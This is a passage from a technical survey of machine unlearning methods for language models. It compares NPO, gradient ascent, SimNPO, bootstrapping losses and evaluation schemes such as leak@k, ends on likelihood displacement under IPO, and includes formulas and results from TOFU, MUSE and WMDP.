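At $\beta$ = 0.1, the weight on NPO's gradient halves once the text's log-probability has fallen by about 11 nats. With a smaller $\beta$, the log-probability has to fall further before the weight halves. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for the gradient and, after subtracting a constant, for the loss.

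NPO's weight changes the size of a text's gradient but not its direction. If the forget set held a single text and there were no other loss term, plain gradient descent on the NPO loss would follow the same path as gradient ascent, but increasingly slowly, and stopping gradient ascent early would give the same model. NPO can do better than this only when the update includes other texts or another loss term. With many texts, those already forgotten contribute little to the update while the likelihoods of the others continue to fall. With an additional loss on the retain set, that loss gains influence as the weights shrink.

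### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues' main theoretical result compares how fast the two methods move a model away from its starting point. The setting is logistic regression with two classes, where the model's score for an input $x$ is the inner product $\langle x, \theta\rangle$. The forget set has $n$ examples, no more than the number of parameters, and their inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another. Let $D_t$ be the total change in the model's scores on these examples after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Up to constants,

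$$\text{gradient ascent: } D_t \sim \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{NPO: } D_t \sim \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\eta\, t}{n}\right)$$

A simplified version with one example shows why. Under gradient ascent the score falls at a constant rate of 1, so after time $t$ it has fallen by $t$. Under NPO, once the score has fallen by $s$, it falls at a rate of roughly $e^{-\beta s}$. Solving $ds/dt = e^{-\beta s}$ gives $s = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta t)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score falls by about 24 after 100 units of time under NPO, compared with 100 under gradient ascent. After 10,000 units it has fallen by about 69, compared with 10,000.

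The theorem's explanation is limited because it measures movement on the forget set, not harm to anything else. It also assumes nearly orthogonal inputs, which rules out most of the interference between examples through which unlearning damages a language model. Under NPO, movement grows logarithmically and therefore without limit, so the theorem predicts that NPO greatly delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

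### The 2024 experiments

The TOFU experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, with ten passes through the forget set and five random seeds. On the 1% task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step, after fewer than 200 examples, and then dropped sharply. Adding a loss on the retain set did not prevent this. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then fell to a tiny fraction of that. After gradient ascent, the model often produced repeated words or gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak came, so it is hard to know when to stop training, especially since measuring forget quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to replace.

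NPO plateaued after several passes and stayed there. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. This combination was also the only method to exceed 0.05 when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50%, its forget quality was around 0.001 with the default settings. After Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 for the 50% task and 12 for the 90% task, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55 on both.

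The results for forgetting 50% and 90% of authors are less impressive than they look. Forget quality was still measured on questions about the original 10% of authors, as a proxy for the larger set. Utility is also easier to maintain at 90%, because the retain loss trained the model directly on the 400 remaining pairs, which TOFU also uses for three of its nine utility measurements.

### Weighting each token separately

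Wang and colleagues measure the harm done by each unlearning step with the gradient effect, the inner product between the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's prediction loss on other data. A negative value means that the step makes predictions on those data worse. The same kind of inner product determines whether DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response, but here retained texts take the place of that response.

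Over about 60 steps on the 5% task, gradient ascent's effect on the forget set fell from near zero to −350,000, and its effect on other data fell by a similar amount at about the same time. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40, and it was largest in the early layers. Both effects were much smaller under NPO. NPO's weights also tended to be larger for texts whose removal did little harm elsewhere, so NPO does more than stop early. However, those texts also contributed less to forgetting, and removing some texts with middling weights did a lot of harm.

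NPO gives a whole response one weight, so it keeps pushing down tokens that are already forgotten if the rest of the response is not. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the weight is treated as a constant when differentiating, the push on the token's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. At $\alpha$ = 5, which Wang and colleagues used for the smaller tasks, this is 0.059 for a token with probability 0.9, 0.016 at 0.5 and only 0.00001 at 0.1. They also tried token-wise NPO, which computes the NPO weight for each token. The results below are for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, and every unlearning run included a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. Extraction strength measures how much of a memorised answer the model can still complete.

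| Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forgotten | Model utility | Log of forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | −10.0 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −16.3 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | −32.1 |

The two token-level methods are clearly better than NPO on extraction strength and utility, but every method fails on forget quality, and token-wise NPO is as far from the retrained model as the original model was. The measures conflict partly because Wang and colleagues want to erase the targeted knowledge as completely as possible, which is a different goal from imitating a retrained model. NPO fails here even though Zhang and colleagues succeeded with it on the same task and model family. Wang and colleagues trained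 for half as many passes and chose their settings by another procedure, so NPO's results evidently depend a lot on such choices.

### Removing the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Simplicity Prevails* to NPO's use of the original model as a reference. NPO gives the same weight to any two texts whose log-probabilities have fallen equally far, even if the model had memorised one and barely knew the other. It also does not adjust for length, although a fall of 11 is 1.1 per token in a ten-token answer and only 0.11 in a hundred-token one. On the 5% task, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers but 0.58 on the shorter half, and nearly zero on strongly memorised ones. Every weight also starts at 1, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent in the first pass, when Fan and colleagues saw utility drop fastest.

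Their alternative, SimNPO, borrows SimPO's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is an optional margin, normally zero. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight on the gradient is

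$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 4, the second factor is 0.98 for a text with a mean token probability of 0.99, 0.12 for one at 0.5 and 0.0002 for one at 0.1. So a text the model never learned well gets almost no push, even at the first step. As $\beta$ approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each text's push divided by its length.

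On the 5% task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility, against 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. This is weak evidence of an improvement, since the forget quality scores are p-values and both are far above the threshold. The difference was larger on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles or the Harry Potter books. After unlearning the books, the SimNPO model scored 48.3 on questions about retained material and the NPO model 23.7, both down from 67.0 before unlearning.

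### Sparing harmless words

Most words in an answer that a model should forget are not secret. If the answer gives an author's birthplace, unlearning needs to remove the name of the city but not the words "was born in". Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, used ChatGPT to divide the words of each answer into unwanted and general ones. For texts too long for ChatGPT, they masked one word at a time and counted it as general if DistilBERT, a small language model, predicted it correctly.

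Under ordinary NPO, model utility on the 5% task dropped from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words helped, but utility still fell by 74%. The general words also became less likely, even though the loss no longer penalized them. This is the side effect of unlearning that most resembles likelihood displacement. Harmless words lose probability because they share parameters, and often a sentence, with the unwanted words.

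Zhou and colleagues also added ordinary training on the general words and replaced NPO's log-probability with the raw logit of each unwanted token. They made the second change because a model can make a token less likely by raising the logits of all the others, which disturbs its predictions. In the earlier four-token example, a gradient ascent step of size 1 against the token at 0.01 raised the most likely token from 0.80 to 0.890 and cut the second from 0.15 to 0.087. Lowering only the penalised token's logit by 1 moves them to 0.805 and 0.151, so no other token loses probability. This removes the squeezing effect at that position, but the step still changes the hidden state, which affects other logits and predictions on other texts. With both changes, the model kept 70% of its utility on the 10% task and had the best forget quality of the methods compared.

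### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, gradient ascent and NPO were mainly baselines. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which covers 150 models made with eight methods, and *TULIP* (2026) both include NPO, SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU. GradDiff is gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and RMU steers the model's hidden states on the material to be forgotten towards a random direction.

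*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most even-handed comparison, giving each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU. Its forgetting score is higher when the model remembers less. Its privacy score is high when attacks that try to detect training texts work no better than they would on a retrained model. The combined score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility.

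| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO ranks low because it forgot more than the retrained model did, and an attacker can easily detect text with an unnaturally low probability. Its utility is almost perfect, so the low rank has nothing to do with collapse. The ranking depends entirely on the privacy score. Without it, the harmonic mean would be 0.87 for GradDiff, 0.68 for NPO and 0.48 for SimNPO, and the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal, would come last at 0.47. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes give very different orders.

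Results also depend on the random seed. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B with five seeds. On one TOFU task, SimNPO's forget quality ranged from 0.003 to 0.967, so a single run could look like a failure or a near-perfect result. NPO's ranged from 0.065 to 0.367. SimNPO's advantage in utility was much steadier, at about 0.66 against NPO's 0.49.

Training still has to stop at the right time. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, used gradient ascent, two variants with retain terms, and NPO to make four models of about 12 billion parameters stop repeating disinformation narratives. They saved checkpoints every ten steps and found that early ones often still repeated the narrative, while late ones avoided it mainly by giving repetitive, degraded or empty answers. The useful checkpoints were in between. *H2DF* (2026) builds the stopping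 point into the method by setting a target range for the loss on the examples to be forgotten, instead of raising it indefinitely.

### What a retain loss can protect

Most of the successful recipes above include a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the retain set alongside the forget loss. It directly raises the likelihood of the retain text, which the forget loss does not. Zhou and colleagues tested its importance on MUSE, where the forget sets are large. The table gives scores on questions about retained material. "Targeted loss" is their own method.

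| Method | News, no retain loss | News, with retain loss | Books, no retain loss | Books, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 45.8 | 1.2 | 52.7 |
| Targeted loss | 0.0 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 40.2 |

The original models scored 54.6 and 69.4. Without a retain loss, every method destroyed practically all of the retained knowledge, including the methods designed to prevent collapse. A shrinking weight is therefore not enough to prevent collapse on a large forget set. The high retained scores can also mean the model forgot little. SimNPO with a retain loss scored 35.3 for reproducing word for word the news it was meant to forget, compared with 56.3 for the original model and 19.8 for the retrained one.

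A retain loss can improve forgetting as well as utility. When Zhang and colleagues increased its weight from 0 to 2 on TOFU's 10% task, both utility and forget quality rose. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model responds as a retrained one would. Increasing the weight from 2 to 5 raised utility further but lowered forget quality. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a retain loss that penalized any change in the model's predicted distribution protected other data better than one that trained the model on the retained texts.

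A retain loss cannot make gradient ascent safe, however. The retain loss never falls below zero, but the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the total by making the forgotten texts less likely. A retain loss also gives poor protection to what is closest to the forget set. In Fan and colleagues' results on the 5% task, the probability of correct answers about retained authors dropped from 0.99 to 0.51 after NPO with a retain loss, and to 0.56 after SimNPO. Answers to general questions stayed about as accurate as before. Model utility averages over all three groups of questions, so it shows little of this drop, at 0.57 instead of 0.62. Retained authors differ from forgotten ones only in the facts, so their gradients are probably the most closely aligned with those of the forget set.

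A retain loss does not determine what the model should answer after it unlearns a text. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises gradient ascent, NPO and weighted gradient ascent for leaving the scope of unlearning unspecified.

### How far the parallel with DPO goes

Displacement and the side effects of unlearning share a mechanism, in which lowering one text's log-probability also lowers that of other texts whose gradients point in a similar direction. DPO counteracts this effect on the chosen response by also pushing that response up. Unlearning without a retain loss has no upward push on retained texts, so a retained text's log-probability falls whenever its gradient has a positive inner product with a forgotten text's gradient. With the two gradients from the earlier worked example, DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 0.4 per unit step. Gradient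 ascent, or NPO at its first step, would lower the log-probability of a retained text with the chosen response's gradient by 1.4 per unit step.

Another cause of collapse is a downward push that doesn't weaken. DPO's push weakens as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, and the naive version that Rafailov and colleagues tried without this weakening also degenerated. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a small classifier supports this explanation. With a retain loss added to each method, gradient ascent eventually diverged on the retained data, while NPO and DPO levelled off. Only DPO had a chosen answer, so the weakening push, which both methods share, is the likelier source of their stability. This weakening prevents collapse but not displacement, because in DPO it depends only on the margin and can happen while the chosen response is far below its starting probability.

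Displacement also does narrower damage than collapse. It affects the preferred answer to a particular prompt, and the model usually remains fluent and may even give an equally good answer, whereas collapse ruins its answers to every prompt. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can occur without the other in preference training as well. Of 17 base models trained with a ranking loss on average log-probabilities per token, 14 collapsed, most of them into repeating a single token. One of the 14, Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of the word "crash" although its chosen responses had become slightly more likely. Standard DPO did not cause collapse even with three times the usual amount of training.

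Squeezing cannot explain most of these collapses, because the token that became most likely was typically one to which the base model had assigned an extremely low probability. Li and colleagues trace the collapses to a shift in the hidden states that affects chosen and rejected responses almost equally, so a loss based on the difference between the two responses hardly counteracts it. They did not test unlearning losses, and it is unknown whether the gibberish produced by gradient ascent has the same internal cause.

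## What unlearned models say instead

Under the squeezing effect, the probability that unlearning removes from a text should go mostly to whatever output was already most likely. For a memorised fact, that is often the same fact in different words. Razin and colleagues would call such a shift benign in preference training, because the new answer means the same as the old one, but in unlearning it is a failure. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure spurious unlearning.

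### Two failures on TOFU

Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent and NPO to Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's 10% task and generated answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The original answer had zero probability and zero word overlap with the new one, which would normally count as perfect forgetting. Llama 3.1 8B also repeated "always" when asked which city the Acropolis is in.

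NPO's failure is harder to notice. The original answer to one question is that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06. The ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the original in the same order, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score covers only the exact original sentence, which is unlikely once the model opens with "She" instead of the author's name, whatever language it would go on to name.

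This example is weaker than it looks, because English is a reasonable guess for a model that has never read about the author. Some of the paper's other examples have a similar problem. Two questions, about growing up in Taipei and in Baghdad, already name the city that the answer repeats. A better example is a question about a book similar to "The Town That Drowned". After NPO, the 8B model still named "The Village That Vanished", an invented title it could hardly have guessed, even though the original sentence's probability had fallen to 0.17.

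### Where the probability goes

To find out whether such cases are typical, Li and colleagues collected alternative answers from the original model by beam search, which extends several promising partial answers at once. They sorted these answers by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A second language model then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the one to be forgotten. The most likely answers were the closest. The NPO model's answers scored only slightly below this top group and above the middle one. A retrained model's answers, which provide a baseline for how much similarity guessing alone produces, scored much lower.

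They also tracked the log-probability of each group during training. Under both methods, the most likely alternatives at first gained probability as the target lost it. Their probability later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with the rest of the model's abilities, but stayed high under NPO. This is consistent with NPO's push against the target, which weakens during training and was never aimed at the paraphrases.

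Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, saw paraphrases of both responses lose probability during DPO. The two findings are compatible. A paraphrase loses probability because it shares much of its gradient with the target, but it gains probability from squeezing if the model already ranks it near the top. Li and colleagues selected their alternatives for that high ranking.

### Pushing the alternatives down too

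Their remedy is to penalise what the model would otherwise say, and it comes in two versions. BS-T (for "bootstrapping-token") works at each position of the forgotten text. Let $p_v$ be the model's probability for token $v$, $y$ the token to forget, and $P_k$ the total probability of the $k$ most likely tokens. BS-T rescales those $k$ probabilities so that they add up to one, which gives $q_v = p_v / P_k$, and sets $q_v$ to zero for all other tokens. It then mixes the result with the original target:

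$$t_v = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[v = y] + \lambda\, q_v$$

Training minimises $\sum_v t_v \log p_v$ and treats $t$ as a constant. With $\lambda$ at zero this is gradient ascent. Because the $t_v$ add up to one, the softmax derivative gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = t_v - p_v, \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,(p_v - t_v)$$

The paper prints this gradient with the opposite sign, as $p_v - t_v$, which belongs to ordinary training *towards* $t$. With the correct sign, the logit of a likely alternative changes by

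$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P_k}\right)$$

Under gradient ascent the bracket is 1, so BS-T reduces the lift that alternatives receive. But it lowers an alternative's logit only if $\lambda$ is greater than $P_k$. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$ for the 8B model, so the ten most likely tokens would have to hold less than 20% of the probability in total. When a model is confident, they hold nearly all of it, so $q_v$ is almost equal to $p_v$ and the update is about $1-\lambda$ times the gradient ascent update.

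BS-T makes little difference in the earlier four-token example. A gradient ascent step of size 1 raised the favourite token's probability from 0.80 to 0.890. BS-T with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 3$ raises it to 0.876, the same as a gradient ascent step of size 0.8.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found that the probabilities of both the target and its likely alternatives fell steadily under BS-T. On the 10% task with the 8B model, BS-T also scored 0.63 overall, against 0.50 for GradDiff, the same method with $\lambda = 0$. A weaker forget term relative to the retain loss probably does not explain the difference, because they also tuned GradDiff's retain weight. The formula for a single position does not explain the gain either, which may come from positions where the model is unsure or from changes in shared parameters.

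BS-S ("bootstrapping-sequence") penalises whole answers. For each question about forgotten material, the model generates several answers of its own, and these join the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{original answers}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{sampled answers})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss, and Li and colleagues mostly use BS-T. This part of the method is off-policy if the samples come from the model before training and on-policy if they come from the current model.

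How the answers are sampled matters more than it may seem. Suppose the current model generates them with its unmodified probabilities, and plain gradient ascent pushes each one down equally. The average push is then

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Likely answers receive more pushes, but each push on an unlikely answer has a larger effect on the others, and the two cancel. BS-S avoids this by favouring confident answers, for instance with a lower sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. The most likely answers then receive more than their share of the penalty.

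### How much the remedy gains

The scores below are harmonic means of forgetting and utility on TOFU, and higher is better. All the unlearning runs included a retain loss.

| Forget set | Model | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
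| 5% | 3B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 8B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 3B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 8B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S beats NPO in every row. The gain is 0.03 to 0.07 on the smaller forget sets, but only 0.01 to 0.03 on the 10% task, where Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem. BS-T is mostly level with NPO or slightly ahead, and behind in one row. Each score is a single figure with no spread over random seeds, and the choice of seed changed results considerably in other TOFU experiments.

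Sampling answers also adds little to a loss that already works. When Li and colleagues used NPO as the loss inside BS-S, the 8B model scored 0.63 on the 10% task, the same as with NPO alone. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, BS-S raised the score from 0.50 to 0.52.

NPO and BS-S both brought Zephyr-7B close to guessing on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, but BS-S preserved more of the model's general knowledge. The original model scored 64% on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing gets 25%. NPO reduced these scores to 27% and 30%, and BS-S to 26% and 27%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model scored 58% before unlearning, 54% after BS-S and 44% after NPO. RMU, which alters hidden states instead of lowering the probability of answers, scored slightly higher than BS-S, at 55%.

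The sample answers show a drawback that does not appear in the averages. When asked what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the BS-T model gave a fluent but wrong answer, naming a Taiwanese dialect. The BS-S model also did not mention English, the correct answer, but its sentence broke down into strings such as "hers-been translation agony".

### What low scores fail to show

Low target probability and low word overlap do not show that a model has lost the knowledge. The forgetting score in the TOFU table combines four similar automatic measures, so it shares some of the weakness that Li and colleagues criticise. One of the four does use a paraphrase, however.

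A very low score can mean that a method went too far. After unlearning the Harry Potter books in the MUSE benchmark, BS-T and BS-S both scored zero for knowledge of the books, while a model retrained without them scored 0.303. SimNPO scored almost the same as the retrained model, 0.301, but Li and colleagues call its forgetting far from complete. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out more generally in *Position* that refusing every question can lower a model's ROUGE score towards zero while moving the model away from the retrained one.

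A judge model can compare meanings instead of words. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) checked both approaches against human judgements on 360 questions. ROUGE-L, which compares words, agreed poorly with the human judgements, while the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed almost perfectly. The researchers also asked each question in up to 15 rewordings, with and without other questions placed before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking once, this raised measured knowledge by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned ones.

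Li and colleagues' printed prompt for rating similarity defines a score of 5 both as success and as an answer identical in meaning to the one to be forgotten. They count high similarity as a leak in their beam-search measurement, but report higher similarity scores for BS-T and BS-S as an improvement in their final comparison of methods. Unless they reversed the scale for one of the two, these readings conflict, so the judge's scores are poor evidence that their method stops paraphrases.

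### Asking the same question many times

Greedy decoding shows only one answer, but deployed models usually sample tokens from their predicted probabilities. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore sampled many answers to each question and calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next one leaks. If none of 200 samples leaks, their formula still gives an upper limit of 1.5% per answer, at 95% confidence. A chance that small matters if a user can keep asking, because a fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers.

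Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a score. They sampled 200 answers to each question and used a language model to check whether each answer implied the true one. Leak@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers does. If $c$ of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{200}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. They also propose a method called RULE, which repeatedly samples answers from the current model, picks out those that leak and adds them to the forget set. This resembles BS-S with a filter, so the push falls only on answers that reveal the fact.

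Partial model collapse (PMC), from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), keeps training the model on a selection of its own answers, so that its responses drift away from the original ones. It doesn't use gradient ascent on the answers to be forgotten. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's 10% task. The last column is the average score for answers about retained authors.

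| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but most of NPO's score of 0.745 is not evidence of remaining knowledge. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it produced the right answer at least once in 128 attempts for 62% of the questions. Singh and colleagues note that many TOFU questions can be answered with yes or no, so a model that keeps guessing will often be right.

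The excess over the retrained model is more informative than the raw score. With one answer per question, the original model scores 0.119 above the retrained model and the NPO model 0.037 above it, so NPO removed about two thirds of the excess. With 128 answers, the excess is 0.264 for the original model and 0.123 for the NPO model, so NPO removed only about half. Repeated sampling reveals knowledge that a single answer misses, but less than one would infer from the raw scores. RULE and PMC score far below the retrained model, so they also suppress correct guesses.

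One example shows both kinds of replacement in the same model. When asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, the retrained model invented "Amos Golan". With sampling restricted to the most likely tokens, the NPO model's most revealing answer out of 128 was also "Amos Golan". When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from all tokens at the same temperature, the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, appeared. In another of their examples, a model assigned very high probability to the remaining sensitive tokens once sampling had produced the first. Lowering the probability of the first token can therefore hide a fact that the model can still complete once that token appears.

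### When a wrong answer is the right one

Whether displacement is a fault in unlearning depends on where the probability goes and what the unlearning is for. If the goal is to delete data, answering "Amos Golan" is a success. Yoon and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" should be reserved for this goal, with a retrained model as the standard. They expect a model that lacks the evidence to make up an answer sometimes, as a result of removing information. A correct answer can also be legitimate if the fact also appears in the permitted data. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts false answers, and adds that they may come from the original fine-tuning rather than from unlearning.

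The objection is that few people who ask for deletion want the model to invent answers instead. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a stand-in for the retrained model gave plausible but false answers about the forgotten material. It warns that nobody can predict what such a model will say, and that the false answers could lead to lawsuits. Someone who has their data removed might find the model making up facts about them.

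Both positions are reasonable, but they serve different goals. A retrained model is the right standard for claiming that the data no longer influence the model. An operator who wants the model to admit ignorance also needs a rule about what it should say. A leaked paraphrase such as "The Village That Vanished" fails both standards, since a retrained model would almost never produce it.

Neither gradient ascent nor NPO specifies what should replace the forgotten text, and a method that avoids gradient ascent can leave this unspecified too. Models unlearned with partial model collapse gave invented facts, gibberish or refusals, and *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* did not try to control which.

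Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to give a specific replacement answer, "No idea", to questions about the facts to be forgotten, using a loss with an upper and a lower limit. It also trains the model to match the original model's predictions on the retain set. On their own set of little-known historical facts, the share that Llama 3.2 3B could still answer under at least one wording of the question fell from 76% to 0%. The model's general responses stayed about as good as before, winning 48% of comparisons with the original model's, against 27% for NPO.

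A model trained to give a chosen replacement can still retain the knowledge it was meant to forget. The retain set contains related facts but not the forgotten ones. Fine-tuning on it recovered 23% of the forgotten answers after the standard 200 steps of JensUn, but only 3% after 400 steps.

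## Displacement in IPO and SimPO

Like DPO, and unlike the unlearning losses, IPO and SimPO push the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. IPO changes when the two pushes stop, and SimPO changes their relative strength. On ordinary preference data, chosen responses have usually still lost probability under both losses.

### The IPO loss

Let $m = M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}$ be the amount by which the model's margin exceeds the reference model's. The IPO loss for one pair is

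$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant and $1/(2\tau)$ is the target for $m$. Differentiating with respect to the two log-probabilities gives the weights

$$d_w = d_l = 2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - m\right)$$

DPO's weights are also equal to each other, at $\beta/(1 + e^{\beta m})$. So for the same model and pair, IPO below its target moves the parameters in the same direction as DPO, and only the step size differs. If a small DPO step would make the chosen response less likely, so would a small IPO step. On a batch of pairs, the two losses can still move the parameters in different directions because they weight the pairs differently.

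The table shows the weights at increasing margins as percentages of their starting values, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an IPO target of 10.

| Growth in margin | DPO weight | IPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 76% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 0% |
| 20 | 24% | −100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | −400% |

DPO always pushes to widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, though less strongly as the margin grows. IPO does so only until the margin reaches a target. Past the target, its loss pushes the chosen response's probability down and the rejected one's up.

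### What the target limits

IPO's target, like the DPO loss, constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities and does not fix their individual values. For the earlier pair, which starts at −20 and −22, a target of 10 makes the IPO loss zero at −15 and −27, but also at −25 and −37 or at −100 and −112.

A target margin can still limit displacement indirectly. In the earlier example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.7, a unit step lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 0.4 and widened the margin by 2.2. At that rate, widening the margin by 10 lowers the chosen response's log-probability by about 1.8. If the margin has then reached its target, IPO stops, whereas DPO keeps widening it more and more slowly. But the rate changes as the gradients change, and updates on other pairs can lower both responses' log-probabilities by the same amount. This leaves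 the margin unchanged, so the loss does not correct the fall.

Razin and colleagues prove that when a model trains on a single pair with infinitely small steps, the margin never passes the target. In practice, a large step or an update on another pair can push it past the target. In the example, the reversed update would then raise the chosen response by 0.4 and the rejected one by 2.6 for each unit of weight, which undoes some of the displacement. If the two gradients had a cosine of zero, the reversed update would instead lower the chosen response by 1 and raise the rejected one by 4, even as the loss fell. A DPO step cannot lower a pair's loss this way, because DPO's loss on a pair falls only when the margin grows.

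### IPO on a single prompt

The theorems of Razin and colleagues apply to IPO because they cover any loss that is a convex, differentiable function of the margin and decreases at the start of training. Razin and colleagues also repeated their main experiments with IPO, starting with the single-prompt experiment. As before, the figures give the largest drop from any step to a later one.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO | IPO |
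|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 |
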